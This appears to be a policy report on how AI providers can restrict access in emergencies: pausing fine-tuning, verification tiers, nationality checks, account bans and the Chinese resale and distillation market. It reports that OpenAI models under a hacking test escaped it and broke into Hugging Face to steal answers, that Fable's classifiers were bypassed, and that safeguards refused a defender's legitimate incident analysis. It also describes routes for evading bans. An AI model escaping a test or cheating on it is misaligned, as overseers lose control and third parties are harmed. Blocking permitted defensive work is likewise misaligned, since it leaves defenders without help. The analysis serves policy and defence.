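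The experiments are better evidence for testing tuned models and keeping a working serving switch than for closing fine-tuning altogether. They tested models that nobody was using for real work on small sets of questions, and did not measure harm to anyone. If a few hundred good examples can repair a model, a provider that knows which customer's model is affected may be able to fix it instead of withdrawing it. Because the effect also occurs in open-weight models, closing a hosted service would not prevent people from producing it elsewhere.

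### What would remain available

A customer who lost access to OpenAI's service could still buy fine-tuning of hosted models from the large cloud companies. Google is expanding its offer. It made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026), and it lets customers continue training a model they have already tuned. Microsoft lets existing customers tune GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. In a February 2026 blog post, it advertised itself as the only company that would offer tuning of GPT-4o from April, and reported hundreds of customers for tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026).

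Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers fine-tuning for several of Amazon's own Nova models and one of Anthropic's through its Bedrock service. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, as available for fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, from November 2024, described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. Suspending fine-tuning there could therefore stop customers from getting altered versions of Claude through a managed service, while two companies would have to act to do the same for OpenAI's models.

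The insurer could move its work fairly easily because it still has the file of letters and ideal summaries. It might need to change the format and would have to test the new model, but it has already done the expensive part, writing the examples. Microsoft's February post invited customers to bring their training data and existing OpenAI code.

A customer who could no longer tune a hosted model could also turn to an open-weight one through the same cloud company. The cloud companies rent machines on which customers can tune these models, and also run services that handle the technical work. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and four sizes of Google's own Gemma 3. Microsoft has added Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B to its service, and promotes them as just as easy to tune as OpenAI's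 hosted models.

The cloud company could refuse these jobs too, if it knew about them and wanted to. This would be harder when a customer rents bare machines and runs its own training software, as in Google's *End-to-end guide* to tuning the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on a cluster of computers. No provider can shut off training on a private machine. Techniques such as LoRA, which Sawers notes are unaffected by OpenAI's decision, make this training affordable for smaller models because they train a small set of additional numbers and leave the original weights unchanged.

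How much a user loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far it trails hosted models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available hosted models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six months.

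These figures probably overstate the loss for someone who wants to fine-tune. OpenAI never let self-serve customers fine-tune its newest models. Its guide lists three sizes of GPT-4.1, all from April 2025, for the kind of training described above, and customers in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* also mention o4-mini, for another method. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were far more recent than any of these, so a customer with enough hardware might start from a better model than the one OpenAI withdrew. Customers who need a managed service have weaker options, because the open-weight models on the cloud companies' lists are mostly smaller and older than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

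Suspending fine-tuning also would not stop prompting. Anyone with access to the base model can still include instructions and examples in each request, and OpenAI's main reason for closing its service was that this now works well enough for most purposes. A person who had planned to fine-tune a model to write convincing fraudulent emails might get much of the same result from a prompt, although the base model keeps its original safeguards and may refuse. The provider's own training would also continue, since the switches apply only to customers' jobs. Suspending fine-tuning would not fix a fault in the base model.

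### Whether closing the service is worth the cost

The best argument for suspending a fine-tuning service is that the provider cannot reliably screen the training data or the resulting models. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a malicious customer's training data may look innocent and that the resulting model may behave well when the provider tests it. With an ordinary request to a hosted model, the provider can examine the question and the answer, but with a fine-tuned model it has to judge in advance how the model will respond to questions nobody has asked yet. If the provider stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, it no longer has to make that judgement, and customers cannot create new altered versions of its models on its servers.

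Most customers, however, have legitimate reasons for using the service, and some have built products on it. Cosine, which sells an AI programming assistant, trained GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work so that it would produce changes engineers could add directly to their projects. The job site Indeed used fine-tuning to personalise recommendations for job seekers. Microsoft reports that Docusign, which manages electronic documents, cut its cost per document by more than half and doubled its speed with tuned models. These are suppliers' success stories, so they probably show fine-tuning at its best, but a company would find it hard to give up savings on that scale at short notice.

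OpenAI is right that prompts can replace some of this work, but not all customers agree that prompts can replace their tuned models. One participant in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* uses a tuned version of GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and finds that prompts do not keep a character's personality consistent. Customers who rely on a long prompt full of examples also have to send it with every request, which is expensive and slow when a company processes millions of documents.

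Closing a fine-tuning service would also hinder outside safety research. Betley and colleagues could study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o only because OpenAI let paying customers train it. Researchers can repeat much of the work on open-weight models, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues did, but they cannot tell from those models alone how the same training would affect a company's newest hosted model. Since May 2026, research groups that had never used OpenAI's service have been unable to sign up for it. A provider could make an exception for approved researchers, but it would have to decide whom to approve.

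Suspension would also push some users to places where nobody can watch them. A person who tunes an open-weight model at home faces none of a hosted service's checks. The evidence that customers would move is thin but plausible. In Austin's forum thread *Request*, a customer who runs a Korean document-editing service on tuned Gemini models wrote that without a newer tunable version they would have to look for entirely different platforms and models. Legitimate businesses would probably move to another managed service. Malicious users have more reason to prefer a private machine, and the more capable ones may already have moved to one. If so, closing the hosted service would mainly stop people without the skill or hardware to do the same.

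A short freeze on new jobs is a reasonable response to a specific fault in screening. It disrupts customers relatively little, because their existing models continue to work, and it keeps the number of suspect models from growing while the provider tests those it has. Permanent closure is much harder to justify on safety grounds while other companies sell the same service and capable open-weight models are free to download. Closure would make more sense for a hosted model well ahead of anything people can tune elsewhere, though it is easier for a provider never to open such a model to fine-tuning.

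## Narrowing access by tier and identity check

Closing a fine-tuning service takes one feature away from every customer. A provider can also close a feature or a whole model to only some customers if it has sorted them into access tiers, which are levels of service with their own conditions of entry. In an emergency, the provider can use only the tiers and checks it has already built.

### What providers check

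The lightest check is payment. Google's *Billing* page sorts Gemini API customers into tiers by how much they have spent and how long ago they first paid. Linking a billing account puts a customer in Tier 1, which caps spending at $250 a month. Tier 2 requires $100 in past payments and three days since the first payment, and Tier 3, the highest, requires $1,000 and 30 days. Upgrades are automatic and usually take about ten minutes. These rules limit how much a new customer can do in the first few weeks, but they don't depend on what the customer wants the model for.

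Providers check customers who want help with cybersecurity much more thoroughly, because finding a flaw to repair takes the same skill as finding one to exploit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a programme that gives approved security workers fewer refusals or a specialised model. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's overview of its Daybreak programme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

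| Tier | Who may join | Main checks | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, company registration details, description of the work | Target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Also evidence of skill, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
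| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Also authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | No target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key | No fixed time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | No fixed time |
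| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Background check on security history and ethical record | No fixed time |

The tier a customer needs depends on what they intend to do. Anthropic's Defense Access covers work such as investigating an attack or analysing malicious software, while a company that breaks into its clients' systems with their permission needs Red Team Access. Approval normally covers only the customer's own systems, so a security firm must apply again before it uses Claude on a client's behalf. OpenAI and Google forbid customers from passing their access on to others.

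Anthropic relies on customers' own statements for some of these conditions. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use, and Anthropic asks for documents mainly to prove their competence. It enforces other rules in software. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived API keys, which a thief could use to access a trusted customer's tier from anywhere.

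An identity check establishes who someone is, which is weak evidence of what they will do. Resellers can also pass a check and then sell access to people who could not pass it.

### Project Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Nolan (2026) reported that on 7 April 2026 the company gave technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it had kept from the public because it feared a rise in large AI-driven cyberattacks. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source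 software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them because of the damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

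OpenAI relied more on verifying applicants than on choosing partners. A week after Glasswing began, it added tiers to its existing trusted-access programme and offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users who passed the highest level of verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. They differ mostly in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check Fable's requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.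 It lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work the same way. On a test of scientific work listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered. Someone who never works on restricted subjects would notice little difference between them.

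Access to Mythos has become much easier to get since April. Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now includes it, so a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply through Defense Access. Their access would come with more safeguards than a professional testing team's.

Mythos and Fable are the same model and differ only in their safeguards, so Anthropic can move a customer from Mythos to Fable without cutting them off completely. But a person who gets past Fable's classifiers may reach abilities that Anthropic meant only for Mythos customers, and closing Mythos would not stop them. A reported bypass of this kind led to the US order in June, after which Anthropic withdrew both models.

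### Choosing what to close in an emergency

OpenAI can close the top tier quickly because the controls already exist. When a customer's administrator changes the Daybreak setting for an API project, OpenAI allows about 15 minutes for the change to take effect. Switching the tier off for all customers on its own servers should not take much longer. OpenAI would also have to close the tier on partners' cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock, where Daybreak Blue and Red run under their own model names.

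Suspending special access stops use only by approved customers. That is enough if one of them is misusing the model or has had an account stolen, but if the provider knew which customer it was, it could suspend just that one. It does nothing about misuse from ordinary accounts. The provider has already vetted everyone who loses access, including some people who protect hospitals and power grids. They could still use the standard model, but they applied for special access because of its refusals.

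If the provider closes open sign-up, it can refuse new accounts almost immediately. Current customers lose nothing, so all current use continues. Closing sign-up stops banned users from returning under new names and prevents a rush of newcomers after somebody publishes a way around the safeguards. People who opened spare accounts beforehand can still use them.

A milder version would lengthen the waiting periods in a system like Google's, so that newcomers could still join but could not use the model heavily for some weeks. Either way, the honest users who lose out are newcomers. A few days' delay is a nuisance for most of them, but it could be serious for an organisation that has just discovered an attack and wants help with it.

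Requiring everyone to verify again can reach far more of the model's use. Cutting off access until people verify works faster than setting a deadline, which is no help in an emergency if it is weeks away. OpenAI has done both on a small scale. It gave individual members of its programme until 1 October 2026 to add a hardware security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had given the date as 1 September and said members who missed it would drop to standard access.

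When OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process, it first removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, then asked their owners by email to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It also apologised for the disruption.

Cutting off every customer in this way would close access within minutes, but restoring it might take weeks. Anthropic's Red Team reviews already overrun their two-week target because of high demand. If a provider had 100,000 business customers and could check 2,000 a day, the last customer would wait 50 days. Some honest customers would fail at first because of a blurred photograph or an expired document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies and digital IDs, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed check. A criminal with a genuine passport and no record might pass on the first day.

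Starting with the top tier would usually make more sense. It has fewer members, they have the most dangerous access, and the provider already has evidence to check them against. Verifying everyone is worth the disruption only if the provider believes ordinary accounts are causing serious harm and cannot tell which ones.

### Location, ownership and nationality

A government order or a company policy may exclude customers because of their location, their company's ownership or their nationality. The same person may pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a block on requests from France would not affect a French engineer who works in Boston for the American subsidiary of a Japanese bank. Nor would a ban on Chinese-owned companies, but an order that barred all foreign nationals would exclude her.

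A provider can check location immediately, because every request arrives from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and commercial databases match these numbers to countries. A user can easily evade this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a request appear to come from another country. API requests also tend to come from the customer's server, which may be far from the person using it. OpenAI applies a stricter check to its GPT-6 Cyber model, accepting requests only from addresses that the customer has registered. This would stop a thief from using a stolen key from an unregistered address, but the customer has to supply the addresses beforehand.

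Ownership takes longer to establish. Anthropic's business check requires a company's legal name, address and registration number, but its list of required information does not mention owners. A provider could immediately block subsidiaries it already knew about, but tracing a company's ownership through several holding companies might take days, and some countries do not publish owners' names. If the provider traced ownership when each customer joined and recorded it on the account, it could later block a whole group of companies in minutes.

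Nationality is the hardest of these to test quickly, because nothing in a request shows it. A passport shows one nationality, but its holder may have another. Anthropic's identity check also accepts driving licences, which many countries issue to foreign residents, so a customer can pass without proving any nationality. For a business account, the person who applies shows an ID on the organisation's behalf, which doesn't show the nationality of colleagues who use the same account.

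The US order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, so blocking foreign addresses would not have satisfied it. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and suspended both models for all users. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved them on 26 June, which suggests that customers a provider can name individually are easier to readmit.

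A provider could prepare for another such order by recording every user's nationality in advance. It would then hold sensitive information about many people for an order that might never come, and would have to update it as staff joined and left its customers' companies. Asking only members of restricted tiers would be more proportionate, but the provider would again not know most users' nationalities if an order covered a model that everyone used.

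### A defender shut out

Tiers can also fail people who deserve a higher one but have not applied for it. The download hub Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when an AI system broke into its servers. OpenAI (2026) later established that its own models were responsible. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were being tested on their hacking ability and had escaped the test to steal the answers from Hugging Face.

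Hugging Face did not know this when it began to investigate. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried leading models through commercial APIs. This meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", so they blocked these requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

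Critics of American safeguards quickly cited the case. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that uneven access to models harms security. Their point is serious because attackers can choose a model without safeguards, while defenders who use hosted models have to work within them.

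Supporters of tiers can reply that defenders already had a way to get access. OpenAI had launched its trusted-access programme early in the year, and Anthropic's verification programme was running by 2 June. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the breach. When Soni and Singh asked whether safeguards were hindering cybersecurity work, OpenAI pointed to its statement that it had now brought Hugging Face into the programme. On this view, Hugging Face ran into the safeguards for unverified users because it had not applied for trusted access.

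This reply is mostly right, but enrolment might not have solved the whole problem. Incident response and malware analysis are now standard uses of the lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, so much of the log would probably not have been blocked. However, both companies warn that approved users may still meet refusals. Hugging Face also did not name the providers that blocked it, so outsiders cannot check what those providers' programmes would have allowed at the time.

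Hugging Face drew a more moderate conclusion than its critics or its chief executive, Delangue. It wrote in its disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue, whose business depends on open models, later said on television that the company "couldn't have done it with an API" (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the company could not have done it with the API access it had that week.

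### Enrolling before the emergency

Hugging Face needed an answer within hours, but Anthropic's fastest tier aims to decide in two days. After approval, an administrator usually still has to assign the access to particular staff or workspaces, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days. An organisation that applies after a security alert may well finish its investigation before it gets access.

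A security team should therefore apply for access before an attack, from the account it would use to respond to one, because approval at Anthropic does not carry over to an organisation's other accounts. It should then turn the access on and test it by sending the model part of an old attack log. If the safeguards still block the log, the team has time to ask the provider why.

The team also needs a fallback, since the provider may close the top tier during the kind of emergency the team enrolled for. Hugging Face recommends keeping a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines. The stolen passwords in an attacker's log then stay on those machines too, which no access tier can offer. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford the hardware for a large model, so they depend more on getting into a programme.

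Most defenders are still outside these programmes. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* counts more than 650 partners in Fairwind, and Glasswing had invited about 200 by June, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* has since announced that customers on its Enterprise plans can have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws through a separate product, Claude Security.

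Before an emergency, a provider should also decide which enrolled responders would keep their access if it closed the top tier, and how it would confirm that they still controlled their accounts. Otherwise it could shut out defenders who had enrolled in advance along with everyone else.

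## Banning accounts and whole classes of customer

A ban removes a customer altogether, rather than limiting which services they get as an access tier does. A provider can ban individual accounts, everyone in a country, or every company with a certain kind of owner. Most of the public evidence on bans concerns Chinese users of American models. It suggests that bans are easy to impose but hard to maintain, because excluded users can buy access through a large resale market.

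### Accounts, countries and owners

A provider bans an account because of what somebody has done with it. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a routine case in which Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across many conversations, found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write search-engine spam. Anthropic banned the accounts. Other customers don't notice such bans.

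A country block rejects requests based on where they come from. OpenAI never officially offered its API in China, but for a long time it answered many requests from there. In June 2024 it warned those customers, and on 9 July it began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud. According to RTÉ, the absence of ChatGPT has helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu develop their own models, while some people in China still reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs.

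Companies could also avoid a country block by using a subsidiary abroad. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced an ownership rule to try to prevent this. The rule excludes organisations subject to control from places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever their offices are. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first time an American AI company had limited sales in this way.

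The word "indirectly" makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Germany. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company only 36% of the German firm, but it can control that firm through the one in Singapore. The announcement includes no method for counting ownership through such a chain, although its broader wording about control seems to cover this case.

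### How companies got round the ownership rule

By July 2026 the Financial Times had found several large Chinese companies still using Claude. The Free Press Journal, summarising its report, describes three routes:

- Ant, the Chinese financial technology company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore business.
- ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through VPNs.
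- Some companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

Each route would need a different remedy. Anthropic could have caught the Singapore accounts by checking who owned the business, since the rule plainly covers that business. An ownership check would not catch an engineer's personal subscription, because the account need not name the employer. For access through a cloud service, the cloud provider holds the customer records and would have to apply the rule itself.

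Anthropic may know very little about customers who use its models through another company's service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that Amazon promises not to share customers' requests or Claude's answers with the model's developer. That promise protects honest customers' privacy, but it also prevents Anthropic from looking for misuse on Amazon's service as it does on its own API.

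Anthropic responded by looking harder for accounts used from China and for the resellers who supply them. In April, it had already begun asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, Alibaba barred its own employees from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that hidden code in it could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese lab. Anthropic may not have intended its enforcement to have this effect. An Anthropic employee called the code an experiment from March to stop account abuse. Alibaba can discipline staff who ignore its ban, so the ban may have reduced the company's use of Claude Code more than Anthropic's rule did.

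### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed account of mass evasion. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer might send a strong model 100,000 programming problems and train a weaker model to imitate the solutions. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that produced over 16 million exchanges.

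| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, understanding of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use and coordination of software tools |

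MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic said it had identified all three with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

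Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Withdrawing a single model would probably not have stopped the campaign, because MiniMax could have switched to another just as quickly.

The labs reached Claude through commercial resellers, which spread requests over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and also carried other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

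None of the three companies had publicly answered the accusations when TechInformed reported on them. OpenAI had told a congressional committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was making similar efforts to copy its models, and Google had reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. These reports make Anthropic's account more credible. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check which company was behind which accounts.

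Critics mostly questioned whether the conduct was wrong, or why Anthropic had chosen that moment to publicise it. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation was "often blurry". Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic might be building a case against selling more advanced chips to China, and Anthropic did use the disclosure to argue for chip controls. Others saw a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot call Chinese labs' training on American models' answers an attack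 while calling American labs' training on the world's writing fair use.

Klaassen's objection is about what the law should allow, and it makes little difference to whether the bans worked. Anthropic had decided not to serve these companies, but if its figures are right, they still used Claude on a very large scale.

### What 670 exchanges per account implies

The campaigns spread sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. If Anthropic had stopped one of these accounts before its first request, the campaigns would have lost about 0.004% of their material. To reduce the total by a tenth, it would have had to stop about 2,400 accounts that early and prevent the resellers from replacing them. It would usually find an account only after some use, and a ban cannot take back answers the customer has already saved.

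The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between the labs. Anthropic reported that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The accounts behind the other two campaigns would then have averaged fewer than 600. Banning a single account would have hurt Moonshot several times as much as the other labs, at least until it found a replacement.

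New accounts are also cheap when a reseller can spread their cost over so many requests. Qian mentions an earlier black market for the identity project Worldcoin, where a scan of a real person's iris sold for under $30. At $30, a new Claude account with a verified identity would add about 4.5 cents to the cost of each exchange if it lasted for 670 exchanges, and 60 cents if it lasted for only 50. Faster detection can therefore make evasion much more expensive, even if resellers replace every banned account.

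A provider would do better to find the network behind the accounts and close them all together. If it could link 20,000 accounts to one reseller, it could ban them all with a single decision instead of 20,000 separate ones. The reseller would have to replace all its accounts at once, and its customers would have no service until it did.

A later campaign suggests that Anthropic had not managed this by the summer. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of sending more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment, according to Euronext. This campaign was much larger than the previous three combined and began two months after Anthropic announced stronger checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most often.

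The average was about 1,150 exchanges per account. If all the accounts were active for the full 45 days, each sent only about 26 requests a day, which a single programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic would therefore have learned very little from the number of requests from one account. Anthropic may also have detected a larger share of the activity than it had in February, so the two totals do not prove that evasion was growing.

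How much the labs gained is uncertain too. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the examples used in one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 model contained 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted text would be far more than that. But the labs did not take equal shares. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than that stage of R1's training used. CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside these companies can measure how much distillation improved their models.

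### The market that resells access

The labs were only some of the resellers' customers. Qian describes a business that operates quite openly and serves professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies. Its central firms, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations", sell customers a way to evade suspensions by passing their requests to Claude or another American model through accounts the customers do not own, then returning the answers.

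Different businesses handle different parts of the work:

- Suppliers provide accounts, identities and means of payment.
- Transfer stations run the software that passes on requests, and take payment in yuan through ordinary Chinese apps.
- Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao.

Few businesses do all of this themselves. If Anthropic shuts down a transfer station's accounts, the suppliers still have more to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian reports that a replacement can be running within hours, so a ban that takes minutes to impose may interrupt the service for only hours.

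There is no reliable estimate of the market's total size, but several details suggest it is substantial. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude's API on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary Beijing office building sold access to American models, according to someone who works there. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) adds that such resellers advertise openly. Qian notes that in April 2026 Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world. Some of that may really be Chinese use, though Singapore also has many technology companies.

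Resellers charge far less than the official price. Qian found that one yuan typically buys a dollar's worth of use, and puts the discount at 70 to 90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers for the security company Vectoral. The ten cheapest had typical discounts of 94 to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

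Nobody could sell Claude at these prices by buying it honestly. Some resellers use accounts paid for with stolen cards, or share a flat-rate subscription among many people. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that the identity company Okta found sellers offering credits that AI companies had meant for new users and start-ups. Qian cites several Chinese developers who say the real profit comes from saving customers' requests and Claude's answers and selling them, for instance as training data. Qian could not verify how common this is. If it is common, a lab could get distillation data by buying these records instead of running its own campaign.

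### What bans still achieve

Bans impose costs on resellers. CNAS found one large transfer station that listed a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. But excluded customers often still pay less than permitted ones, so this cost is not yet high enough to discourage buyers. A ban would deter some people if it made Claude more expensive in China than in California.

However, customers of transfer stations often get a worse model than they paid for. They cannot see which model answers a request, so the operator can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested 17 such services and found widespread substitution. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with almost 84% through Google's own API. This matters to an honest programmer and even more to a lab, which might train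 its next model on thousands of answers from the weaker system.

Bans also contribute to this poor service more directly, because when a reseller keeps changing accounts, the provider can't reuse its earlier processing of a long conversation and the customer has to pay for the same text again. Customers also give up their privacy, since an AI programming assistant may send large parts of a company's code with its requests, and the transfer station can keep all of it. Qian reports warnings that operators could use such records for fraud or blackmail. These risks probably discourage large companies more than students, which may be why Ant and ByteDance reportedly used corporate accounts and personal subscriptions.

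An investigation that leads to a ban may also produce evidence for a court. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure. People had used the service to make sexual deepfakes without the subjects' consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case as an example of how widely these operations are spread and how hard it is to enforce the law against them.

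Collecting evidence can conflict with stopping misuse quickly. Anthropic learned how MiniMax reacted to a new model because it watched the campaign in progress, but each further day would also have given MiniMax more answers. If the aim is to stop dangerous use, the provider should save its records and close the accounts at once. Waiting makes more sense if each answer does little harm and a few more days might reveal the whole network.

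### Legal action against resellers

The legality of evasion depends on the method. The Free Press Journal reports that the methods Ant and ByteDance used broke Anthropic's terms but apparently no American or Chinese law. CNAS considers selling access through stolen or fraudulent credentials likely to be a crime in the United States, possibly including wire fraud and unauthorised access to computers. Transfer stations are technically illegal in China because they offer AI services without the required registration, but Qian finds that the authorities leave most of the small ones alone.

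Providers cannot rely much on copyright. TechInformed cites lawyers who think an AI company probably does not own the copyright in its model's answers, so it must rely on its contract with the customer, who may have signed up under a false name.

Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to act against the resellers. CNAS sets out a detailed programme, which begins with sharing information between companies. Each provider sees only the requests that reach its own servers, and companies hesitate to share what they find because they are unsure how competition and privacy law applies. CNAS wants the US government to confirm that they may share technical signs of abuse. Companies could then exchange "hashes", short codes calculated from suspicious prompts, to check whether they had received the same prompts without showing each other the text. Technology companies already use this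 method to find copies of terrorist videos.

CNAS's other proposals would put pressure on the resellers themselves:

- American prosecutors would seek help from the places where transfer stations operate, and the Treasury would warn banks about the payments that support them.
- The Commerce Department would add foreign resellers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.
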